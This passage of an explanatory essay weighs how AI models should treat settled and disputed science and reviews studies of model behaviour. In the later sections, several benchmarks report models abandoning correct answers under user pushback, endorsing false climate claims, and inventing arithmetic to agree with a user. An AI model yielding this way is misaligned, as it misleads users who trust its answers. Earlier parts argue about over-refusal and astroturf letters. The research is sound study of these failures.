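Experts can also be wrong. In the early 1980s most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had trouble persuading them that bacteria were usually the cause. A model that refused to argue against medical opinion could not have helped them make their case in a grant application. The evidence for the old view of ulcers was much weaker than the evidence linking smoking to cancer, but a model has to be able to recognize that difference.

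Supporters of refusal can answer that a model can still explain what sceptics believe, quote their best arguments and show where they go wrong, and decline only to write the finished article. A rule limited to a few findings as secure as the one about smoking would not have applied to Epstein or Marshall. However, it would do little to stop a campaign, because a sponsor can use another model and much of the material in past campaigns, including the tobacco industry's, did not deny anything outright.

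### What the US government has asked for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which includes giving priority to scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

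The order's examples of ideology concern race and gender, and it does not mention climate change. The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on the same day, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from its guidance on managing the risks of AI. Global Witness overstates this when it describes Trump as declaring that nobody should mitigate the risk of AI misinforming people about climate change. The guidance is voluntary, and deleting a topic from it forbids nothing. Still, companies that follow the guidance would no longer see a reminder in it to check for the problem. In a passage about building power plants and data centres, the plan also promises to reject "radical climate dogma".

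In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts must require compliance with the two principles. Sellers must supply documents such as their usage policies, and users must have a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency can end a contract over a breach and make the seller pay for removing the system.

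What these rules mean for settled science depends on who applies them. One official could reasonably conclude that a model fails the truth-seeking test if it gives equal time to the tobacco industry's old arguments, while another might treat any confident statement about climate change as ideology. The Energy Department report that Nalven gave to the three models has the same date as the order, so people within the government were contesting mainstream climate science while it was writing a test of truthfulness. Nalven sees the government's buying power as an opportunity to get the confidence labels adopted, but doubts that this will happen.

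The neutrality principle could also help. Its rule that users must be able to see a built-in slant is close to what is needed to address the hidden system prompts in OpenAI's policy. The principle applies only to government purchases, but an agency that bought a chatbot from a company with a stake in a regulation could use it to ask what instructions the model had received.

Developers already had reasons to look neutral before the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". A large customer that can cancel contracts gives developers another reason to quote both sides, as Shapiro's neutral reporter does. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this pressure has changed what any commercial chatbot says about climate.

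Some governments are pushing the other way. At least 12 countries endorsed a declaration on the integrity of climate information at COP30. Brazil and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, are backing an international initiative with the same purpose. Global Witness wants regulators to examine how chatbots tailor information to each user. A developer that sells in many countries could therefore face pressure to make its models sound less certain in one country and more certain in another.

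### Three requests

Most of the disagreement between the four views disappears when they are applied to particular requests. Suppose one user asks for a balanced overview of whether smoking causes lung cancer. Another wants the strongest case against human-caused warming for a class debate. A third asks for several dozen opinion pieces disputing the harms of a product, each in the voice of a different invented person.

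| View | Overview of smoking and lung cancer | Debate speech against human-caused warming | Opinion pieces in invented voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the weight of evidence | State that smoking causes it and explain why the old objections failed | Explain the sceptics' arguments together with the replies | Object to false claims |
| Serve the user | The same | Write the speech and label it | Decline if the pieces will pass as real people's opinions |
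| Judge the arguments | The same, but argue from the studies and not from expert agreement | Write the speech | No clear rule |
| Decline to write denial | The same | Decline, but offer to explain the debate | Decline if the pieces deny a settled finding |

All four views lead to nearly the same answer about smoking. The model should state that smoking causes lung cancer and give the main reasons. It can then describe the serious objections of the 1950s, such as R. A. Fisher's suggestion that genes might cause both smoking and cancer. Geneticists have since found variants that affect both how heavily people smoke and their risk of lung cancer, so Fisher was partly right. But each copy raises the risk by only about 30%, far too little to explain the roughly elevenfold difference in risk between smokers and nonsmokers. The model can also mention that most smokers never get lung cancer, which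 doesn't weaken the conclusion.

Climate realists would have little reason to object to this answer. They dispute long-range projections of a complicated system, whereas the evidence on smoking consists of deaths researchers have already counted. Even someone who wants models to refuse requests for denial would accept the answer, because it describes the dissent without promoting it. The views would begin to differ if the user insisted on equal space for both sides, since that amounts to requesting half an essay of one-sided argument.

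The views differ much more on the debate speech. A model that serves the user would write it, while a model that declines denial would not. Under the weight-of-evidence view, the model would explain the sceptics' arguments along with the replies to them, which would teach the student more about climate science but make a poor debate speech.

Another problem is that what the speech could honestly say mostly concerns how much the planet will warm, not whether people are warming it. A model could point out that the climate changed before people burned fossil fuels, that some climate models warm too fast, and that scientists are unsure how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause (the IPCC's likely range is 2.5 to 4°C). In 2021 the IPCC estimated that human activity had caused about 1.1°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, essentially all the warming observed. To argue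 directly against that, the speech would have to use claims that are wrong, such as the Grok 3 paper's argument that human emissions are too small a share of the total to matter.

The model should probably write the speech without inventing evidence, then add a short note on where the science stands, which the student can use to prepare for the replies. Another student will argue the opposite case a few minutes later, which gives the class some protection that the label cannot. The model might also mention that a debate about how quickly to cut emissions would be fairer, and leave the choice to the student and the teacher.

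This answer carries some risk, because the model can't check that there is a class, and a campaigner could send the same request. But a campaigner would gain only one essay of a kind that is already easy to find, while a refusal would fail every student who asked honestly. In a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning seems right for a request this ordinary.

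The opinion pieces raise a different problem, because they misrepresent who wrote them. Suppose the invented nurses, farmers and shopkeepers all argue for a clean-air rule, and every scientific claim in their letters is correct. An editor or official who received the letters would still be wrong about how many people had written and who they were. Neither a weight-of-evidence rule nor a refusal to deny settled findings would catch this, because the science is correct.

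Now suppose instead that the letters are full of false claims about smoking, but a teacher wants them for a lesson on spotting fake campaigns, or a novelist wants them for a book about a tobacco lobbyist. Nobody is likely to mistake the letters' authors for real people, so most of the objection goes away. False content makes a deceptive campaign more harmful, but the deception is mainly about authorship, as it was in Monsanto's work on the glyphosate review.

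OpenAI's policy covers this better than it covers the debate speech. OpenAI rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". By default, its models should also not mislead third parties. But they should help with fiction and role-play, so invented voices are a problem only if readers will take them for real.

A model often cannot tell from the request where the pieces will appear or under whose names, but it can ask. Someone with a legitimate purpose can usually answer easily. A trade association, for example, might want sample letters for its members to adapt and sign, which is an old and generally accepted practice. A dishonest user can lie, or ask for the letters one at a time in separate conversations. The developer is better placed than the model to notice separate requests, because it can see that one account has requested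 forty letters about the same rule, each in a different person's name.

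## How to tell a settled question from an open one

Under any of the four views on balance, somebody has to decide which questions are settled. The usual methods are to survey experts, count papers or read the assessments of expert panels. All can mislead, so it helps to know what each measures.

### Surveys of experts and counts of papers

In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, 82% of whom thought that human activity contributed significantly to rising temperatures. Of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mostly on it, 75 agreed. Critics objected that 77 people are very few, and that a "significant" contribution could mean a tenth of the warming or all of it. Krista Myers and colleagues answered the second objection in *Consensus revisited* (2021) by asking whether the warming was mostly due to human activity. Of 153 confirmed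 climate experts, 98.7% said yes.

In both surveys, agreement rose with expertise. That would happen if the evidence convinces people who know it well, but also if a field attracts only believers. Nearly all homeopaths, for example, presumably agree that homeopathy works. So even when a survey shows that experts agree, somebody still has to examine why.

The best-known count of papers is *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, by John Cook and colleagues (2013). Volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers published between 1991 and 2011. They judged that 3,896 endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it, 40 were uncertain and 7,930 took no position. The endorsements make up 33% of all the abstracts, and the famous 97% comes from leaving out those that took no position.

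The smaller figure is a poor measure of agreement, because scientists rarely restate in an abstract what their readers already accept. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own full papers, the share with no position fell to about 36%, and 97% of the rest endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

David Legates, Willie Soon and two co-authors objected to the categories. They found that only 41 abstracts explicitly attributed most of the recent warming to people, whereas Cook's team had also counted many implicit endorsements. (Legates and Soon later put their names to the Grok 3 paper.) The criticism is fair, but hardly any abstracts passed an equally strict test for rejection. By the volunteers' ratings, 64 abstracts gave a figure when endorsing human-caused warming and nine gave one when rejecting it. The economist Richard Tol argued in 2014 that the volunteers' errors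 had inflated the result and that about 91% was more likely, but he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on newer papers. They found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 published since 2012, and concluded that agreement exceeds 99%. Their figure counts papers with no position as agreeing, which is generous. But even if two thirds of the sample took no position, as in Cook's study, the four sceptical papers would be 0.4% of the remaining 1,000.

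These counts mostly measure what scientists take for granted. A paper on beetles that mentions human-caused warming in its first sentence adds no evidence that humans are causing it. Counts may also become easier to distort. If authors can produce hundreds of formulaic papers a year from one health survey, a company could do the same on a narrow topic that has only 50 papers, though a count of 88,125 would be much harder to shift.

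### Expert assessments and the IPCC's scale

A panel can give a good study more weight than a bad one, unlike a count of studies. More than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers worked on the IPCC's latest full assessment, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025).

IPCC authors express uncertainty in two ways. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a fixed vocabulary, whose main terms are listed below.

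| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood terms are easy to misread. If the IPCC calls a range "likely", there may be as much as a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. The IPCC can also state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when it thinks the evidence is overwhelming.

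The process has weaknesses. Governments have to approve the summaries for policymakers, so the wording is partly a political agreement, as Buck and colleagues point out. The assessments also cover less of the field than they used to. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the number of studies cited, relative to all the climate studies in a major database, fell from 60% in the first assessment to around 15% in the sixth. Some of the fall may reflect a preference for better papers.

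AI could help IPCC authors search more of the literature, although Al Khourdajie thought in 2025 that the available tools could not adequately judge a study's quality or weigh conflicting results. Buck and colleagues describe a possible future in which groups with an agenda use AI to write "shadow" assessments from the same papers and accuse the IPCC of ignoring better work. Such an assessment might look as thorough as the IPCC's, so readers would have to check who took responsibility for it and whether its authors answered outside reviewers in public.

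### Three questions about climate change

The IPCC's successive reports show one question being settled. The 2001 report called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. The 2007 report called human influence the "very likely" main cause, and the 2013 report raised that to "extremely likely". The 2021 report called it unequivocal that people have warmed the planet.

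Progress on climate sensitivity has been much slower. This is how much the Earth's surface would warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled and the climate then had many centuries to adjust. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4°C. Its exact size is still an open question, mainly because scientists are unsure how clouds will respond to warming.

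People sometimes use this uncertainty to cast doubt on the human cause, but a little arithmetic shows why that does not work. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀),

where S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ is the concentration before industry. The concentration is now about 1.5 times what it was then. With S at 2.5°C, carbon dioxide at that level would eventually cause about 1.5°C of warming, and with S at 4°C about 2.3°C. If S were only 1.8°C, the lowest value among the climate models, the warming would still be about 1.1°C.

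Research can estimate the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions, but it can't settle how quickly countries should cut them, because that depends on how to trade one against the other. Two people can agree that climate sensitivity is 3°C and still disagree about how much today's poor should pay to protect people born in 2100, or how much to spend on avoiding an unlikely disaster.

### Glyphosate

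Climate change is fairly easy to sort this way, but glyphosate is harder because official bodies disagree about it and the company that sold it interfered with the scientific literature.

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its panel found limited evidence in people, mainly for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. It also found sufficient evidence in laboratory animals and strong evidence that the chemical can damage DNA. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The EPA and a joint United Nations panel on pesticide residues in food also found a cancer risk unlikely.

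IARC and regulators can reach different conclusions about the same chemical partly because IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while regulators assess risk, meaning how likely harm is at the doses people receive. IARC's categories describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, which is why processed meat is in the same top category as tobacco. A chemical can harm someone who sprays it every week and pose almost no risk to someone who eats bread with traces of it.

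The distinction between hazard and risk does not fully explain the disagreement, though defenders of both sides often suggest that it does. The European authority and a committee of the European Chemicals Agency also reached conclusions about hazard, and they disagreed with IARC about the evidence itself. In 2017 and again in 2022, the committee decided that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

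One reason is that IARC and the regulators relied on different studies. IARC uses only public evidence, while regulators also use confidential studies that manufacturers have to submit. In 2019, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the two sets of evidence on DNA damage. He reported that 70% of the peer-reviewed studies that IARC mostly relied on found damage, compared with 1% of the industry studies that the EPA mostly relied on.

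Bias in how industry produces its studies could explain the gap between industry and published findings on glyphosate, but journals also prefer results that show an effect, which could make the published studies look too alarming. The studies also test different things. Regulators concentrate on pure glyphosate, while many academics test the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. Since 2021 the European Union has required companies to register their safety studies before starting them, which makes it harder to run ten and submit only the three most favorable.

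Studies of people do not settle the matter either. The largest, published in 2018, followed about 54,000 American pesticide applicators and found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 pooled analysis that included this study found a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. About two in 100 Americans develop this cancer in their lifetime, so a 41% increase would raise that to nearly three. An increase of that size would matter a great deal to farm workers, but little can be concluded from it about the risk from food.

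Monsanto's ghostwriting affects these judgements less directly than one might expect, because the retracted 2000 paper was a review and its retraction removed no experiment from the record. But the ghostwriting is good reason to give less weight to the number of favourable reviews, since some that appeared independent came from the company. Regulators depend on company data, so they are more exposed to influence over the original studies, while IARC is more exposed to influence over what gets published. There are interests on the other side too. An outside adviser to IARC's glyphosate panel began working soon afterwards for lawyers who were suing Monsanto.

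A weight-of-evidence answer to whether glyphosate causes cancer would present the danger to heavily exposed workers as an open question. It would also include that regulators broadly agree residues in food are unlikely to cause cancer, and that IARC did not assess the risk from residues. The person asking might find this unsatisfying, but a plain yes or no would go beyond the evidence.

### When a government agency breaks with the wider field

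Many people, and probably many chatbots, rely on government agencies' statements to identify the scientific consensus. Two American cases from 2025 show why this is dangerous.

The first is the Energy Department's climate report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), which Nalven gave to the three chatbots. Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited its five authors in late March 2025 and asked for a draft by 28 May. Christy, Curry and colleagues accept that carbon dioxide warms the climate, but argue that models exaggerate future warming, that the sun's contribution may be underestimated, and that "excessively aggressive" climate policies could do more harm than good. The last claim mixes a value judgement into the science, and it is nearly true by definition, since an excessive policy is one that goes too far.

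More than 85 scientists replied with over 400 pages of comments. Dessler and Kopp's summary, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, gives many examples of selective evidence. The DOE report described "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise at US tide gauges but offered no statistical test. The reviewers found acceleration there, and the worldwide rate of sea-level rise has more than doubled in about 30 years. To argue that climate models predict too much warming, the DOE report highlighted the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet. Nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its five authors' own work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the corresponding IPCC report.

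Tandon, Hickman and colleagues collected more than 100 claims that scientists judged false or misleading in *Factcheck* (2025). The climate scientist Veronika Eyring pointed out that the IPCC already allows for climate models that project warming that is too fast. In September 2025, the National Academies (2025) called the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute" in a study they paid for from their own endowments. House Republicans called the study partisan (Zhang, *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2025).

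The five authors had argued for these positions for years, sometimes in peer-reviewed journals, and are probably sincere. Steven Koonin, one of the five, told The Japan Times (2025) that the scientists' response looked like exactly the discussion he had hoped for. The main problem is how the department used their work. Wright wrote in the foreword that it "faithfully represents the state of climate science today", but five dissenters could hardly produce a representative account in two months.

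The report was meant to help justify repealing the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge declared that the group had been subject to a law requiring advisory committees to have balanced membership and open proceedings (Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). Two weeks later the EPA repealed the finding without relying on the report, calling the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation" (E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*). Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief* suggests that the agency probably thought its scientific claims would not survive in court. That is plausible, but its lawyers may also have chosen the statutory argument because it was the simplest available.

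Environmental groups are challenging the repeal. By mid-August 2026 the appeals court had not scheduled written arguments on the main issues, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that rejects mainstream climate science. The Department of Energy was still presenting the report on its website in May 2026.

The second case is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page on vaccines and autism, which used to say that studies had found no link between the two. The CDC replaced the page on 19 November 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) reports that the new version described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as "not evidence-based", because studies "have not ruled out the possibility"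 that infant vaccines cause it. According to Fierce Biotech's *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence*, the CDC kept the original claim as a heading because of a pledge Kennedy had made to Senator Bill Cassidy to win confirmation.

No study can rule out an effect of every possible size. In a Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, those who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the autism rate of those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. An increase of more than about 2% is unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Under the CDC's new standard, nobody could say that anything does not cause autism. In 1959, leading epidemiologists objected to a similar demand for the last piece of evidence on smoking.

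Researchers have studied the measles vaccine much more than each infant vaccine separately, so the page has a small point. But a 2013 CDC study added up the immune-stimulating substances in all the vaccines children received before age two and found no link with autism. A 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children found no increase in autism among those who had received more of the aluminium used in several infant vaccines. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted in Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), counted more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people.

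The CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but still described the claim as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). By August, Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*). President Trump had nonetheless blamed vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to childhood vaccination.

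A chatbot that relied only on the CDC would have changed its answer about vaccines and autism overnight in November 2025, although the evidence had not changed. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) notes that other pages on the CDC's website still stated at the time that studies show no link. A better test is whether an agency can point to new studies and whether independent bodies elsewhere have reached the same view.

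### When agreement is evidence, and whether policing dissent does harm

A whole scientific field can be wrong, and philosophers have tried to work out when agreement among experts deserves trust. Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that no single scientific method guarantees the truth. In her view, scientific claims earn trust because a community of experts tries hard to find fault with them, and this works best when the experts have different backgrounds and assumptions.

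In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller sets out more specific conditions under which agreement is likely to reflect knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence seem to converge, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Otherwise, a common interest or prejudice might explain the agreement just as well. The consensus on human-caused warming does well by this test. Even ExxonMobil's scientists, whose employer had reason to hope for a different answer, made forecasts that matched those of academics. Wright chose the five people who wrote the Energy Department's report, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence.

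In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann accept that some dissent is harmful but argue that nobody has found a reliable way to identify it. Bad motives are hard to prove, and honest scientists also break methodological rules. Attempts to silence or discredit dissenters may therefore target honest ones and make other scientists reluctant to publish awkward results. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think that many policy disputes are really about values and trust, so insisting on a consensus can distract people from the real disagreement.

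Pressure to present a common front makes agreement less informative, because outsiders can't tell whether experts agree or are only keeping quiet. In the 1956 report on radiation, for example, geneticists hid their disputes to look united. Curry makes a version of this complaint in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), accusing scientific societies of "consensus enforcement". But most of the response to the Energy Department's report was detailed published criticism, which dissenters should expect and which Koonin welcomed.

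The argument about values is only partly convincing. People do disagree about climate policy in ways that no study could resolve. But oil industry planners in 1998 and the strategist Frank Luntz believed that the public's view of the science affected which policies it would support. Campaigns probably wouldn't have spent so much on doubt if they had thought only values mattered.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann's warning applies much more strongly to a model that refuses to write dissenting material than to one that gives a weight-of-evidence answer. A model that refuses must identify harmful dissent, which they think nobody can do reliably. A weight-of-evidence answer only requires a judgement about the claim, and readers can still examine the dissent. That judgement can be wrong, and the harm depends on the direction of the error. In 1964, calling the link between smoking and bladder cancer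 disproved could have discouraged the research that later established it, while calling the link between smoking and lung cancer open would have supported the doubt that tobacco companies were paying to promote.

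## How current models handle settled science

The best language models usually give the right answer when asked plainly about settled science. They become less reliable when a user objects. In 2025, the chatbot Grok sometimes made climate science look like an open question even when no user had objected.

Bad answers have different causes, which need different remedies. A model may answer correctly and then back down when the user disagrees, which is sycophancy. It may give a rejected view too much room because its developer trained or instructed it to seem neutral. Or it may rely on poor sources in its training text or in documents it reads while answering. Researchers have studied sycophancy far more than the other two causes.

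### Plain questions

UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Climate scientists also judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work (Heath, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, 2026).

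The models were worse at judging whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Even the strongest were right only 71% to 77% of the time. This is a problem for Joe Nalven's proposal that models should assess climate arguments themselves instead of deferring to a consensus. A model that misjudges about one piece of evidence in four may still accurately report what experts concluded from all of it.

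Questions about policy produced an even wider gap. The best models were right up to 94.5% of the time about the effect of a single measure, such as a coal tax, on global temperature in 2100 (InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026)). But when researchers asked whether two measures together would achieve more, less or the same as their separate effects added up, the average was 33.8%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a simulation of energy and climate (Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026)). Those answers depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are less certain than the finding that people are warming the planet. Even so, a user who has just read an accurate explanation of the greenhouse effect has no reason to suspect that the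 same model's answer about combining a carbon tax with another measure may be little better than a guess.

### What happens when a user objects

The UNESCO researchers then challenged 15 of the models on questions they had answered correctly. The simulated user first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Every model backed down on some questions, and some endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*).

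About eight in ten of the reversals came at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson mistakenly presents this figure as the share of models that changed their answers. A model that starts with 90% of its answers right and loses 33 points would give up about 37 of every 100 correct answers, roughly 29 of them at the first objection. That is still a serious failure, since a user who merely sounds doubtful would make the model abandon more than a quarter of its correct answers.

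How often a model gives in depends on how the user objects. *EcoEval* (Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes), a benchmark presented at a 2025 workshop, tested eight commercial models on climate questions with numerical answers. The models gave in 8% of the time when the user simply said the answer was wrong, and 23% of the time when the user claimed to have read a different number, twice the true one.

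Plausible errors also swayed models more often than absurd ones. In another part of the test, users stated a wrong number in their question. Models moved towards that number in 32% of answers when it was half the true value, but in only 11% when it had the wrong sign. On 20 simple questions with two possible answers, a user's false belief made little difference.

The models differed greatly. Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, correctly said that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010. The user replied that the correct answer was 180. The model then made up arithmetic and concluded that 180% seemed right, although the oceans cannot absorb more than 100% of the heat. Grok 4 kept its answer when a user gave a figure nearly twice as high for the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and it was among the least sycophantic models overall.

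The benchmark is small, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers, including its own. The models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, so most were about a year and a half old by December 2026.

### Three small models that did not retreat

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) seems to contradict the UNESCO report. Cheon collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's tone from neutral to concerned to strongly sceptical, then measured how often the answers asserted the consensus, hedged or presented two sides.

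None of the models moved towards false balance. Llama asserted the consensus nearly three times as often to a strong sceptic as to a neutral user. Qwen asserted it somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Phrase counts can reflect emphasis rather than substance, so Cheon also had a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers without relying on the counts. The judge picked the reply to the sceptic as firmer in 64% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, which suggests a real but modest shift.

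Mistral's steady answers may not show that it can withstand pressure, because the user's scepticism may have barely affected the model's internal activity. Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether the user was sceptical. It was always right for Llama and Qwen but right only 72% of the time for Mistral.

Results from longer conversations were less reassuring. Over five increasingly sceptical turns, Llama's score for stating climate facts fell by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 3, while its score for rebutting climate myths rose by 0.50. Qwen's overall score fell by 0.22. Cheon used few questions in this part, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Even in a single exchange, Llama rebutted vaccine myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. It had rebutted climate myths more firmly with sceptical users, so a developer who tested only climate questions would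 have missed the problem.

Small models do not always behave differently from the leading models UNESCO tested. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models, including the three that Cheon used, on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report that gives a confidence rating for each finding. The models had to choose the right rating, from low to very high. In some versions, the user insisted on a wrong rating, and some models gave way almost completely.

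| Model | Correct with a neutral user | Correct when the user cited other researchers | Correct when the user questioned the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 4.3% | Not quoted here |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.5% | 7.4% | Not quoted here |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 28.3% | 14.7% |

The last column gives only Llama's figure because Llama stood out there. It mostly held its position when a user cited other researchers but often backed down when asked whether it was sure.

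Cheon's sceptic expressed doubt but left the model free to answer, whereas the user in the test by Koneru and colleagues told the model to give a specific rating. The two experiments also used different measures, so a model could lower its confidence rating for one finding and still state that people are warming the planet. UNESCO's simulated user also disputed the answer directly and repeatedly.

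The answers that models gave up in the confidence test were also unreliable to begin with. The right rating was "high" for 54% of the claims, so a program that always chose "high" would have beaten all three models with a neutral user. The smallest model tested, Gemma 3 270M, scored 54.2% with or without a user citing other researchers. It may simply have chosen "high" nearly every time, in which case its consistency means little, as with Mistral in Cheon's experiment.

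### Newer models are harder to push

Most of the open models in these two experiments were about two years old by December 2026, and all were far less capable than the leading models of that time. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) gives some idea of how much has changed since. Parikh tested about 60 models, released over three years up to September 2026, in nine scripted conversations with four rounds of pressure each.

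More capable models gave way less often. The correlation between capability score and how often a model gave way was between −0.64 and −0.69, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always gave way less. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so Parikh cannot tell whether capability or release date explains the difference.

Only two of the nine conversations concerned facts. In one, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and in the other, a parent insists that water boils at 100°C everywhere. Most of the rest involved requests such as a false doctor's note or praise for a bad career plan. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards kept to the correct answer in both factual conversations, as did at least seven of the nine models OpenAI released in 2026.

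This is hard to reconcile with UNESCO's finding that every model gave way. Press coverage of the UNESCO report does not name the 15 models, so some may have been old. Multiplication is also much easier to defend than a detailed claim about the climate, and Parikh's users did not fabricate evidence. The newest models are probably firmer on climate science than UNESCO's averages suggest, but Parikh's results cannot show by how much.

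### Corrections that readers can miss

A model can disagree with a user and still fail to correct the error. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements made from exam questions. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about it or a professor asked for academic papers.

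When users asked for resources or papers, 65% of the answers disagreed at least partly with the false statement. In 29% of all answers, the model mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreeable part first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60% of its answers. Typically, fewer than half of the answers that disagreed said outright that the statement was wrong. Others used phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", which makes a false claim sound like an open question. In an experiment with 300 people, such answers could leave readers' mistaken beliefs in place.

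The models also disagreed less when the user attributed the false statement to a textbook than to a friend. This is generally sensible because textbooks are usually right. But companies have long tried to get their claims into respectable publications, and a user who repeats such a claim may be asking in good faith.

The exam statements covered many subjects, few of them publicly disputed. GPT-5.5 was also a generation behind OpenAI's newest models by the time the paper appeared, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was even older. Developers might train models to contradict users more bluntly on topics that attract misinformation, but it is unclear whether any have done so.

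| Study | Models tested | Age by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO and University College London | Up to 33 leading models | Not stated in press coverage |
| Lechtenbörger and colleagues | Eight commercial models, including Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet | Mostly about a year and a half |
| Cheon | Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | More than two years |
| Koneru and colleagues | 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters | Mostly about two years |
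| Parikh | About 60 models from 13 developers | From under three months to about three years |
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | Seven models, including GPT-5.5 | From several months to about two years |

### Grok and failure by design

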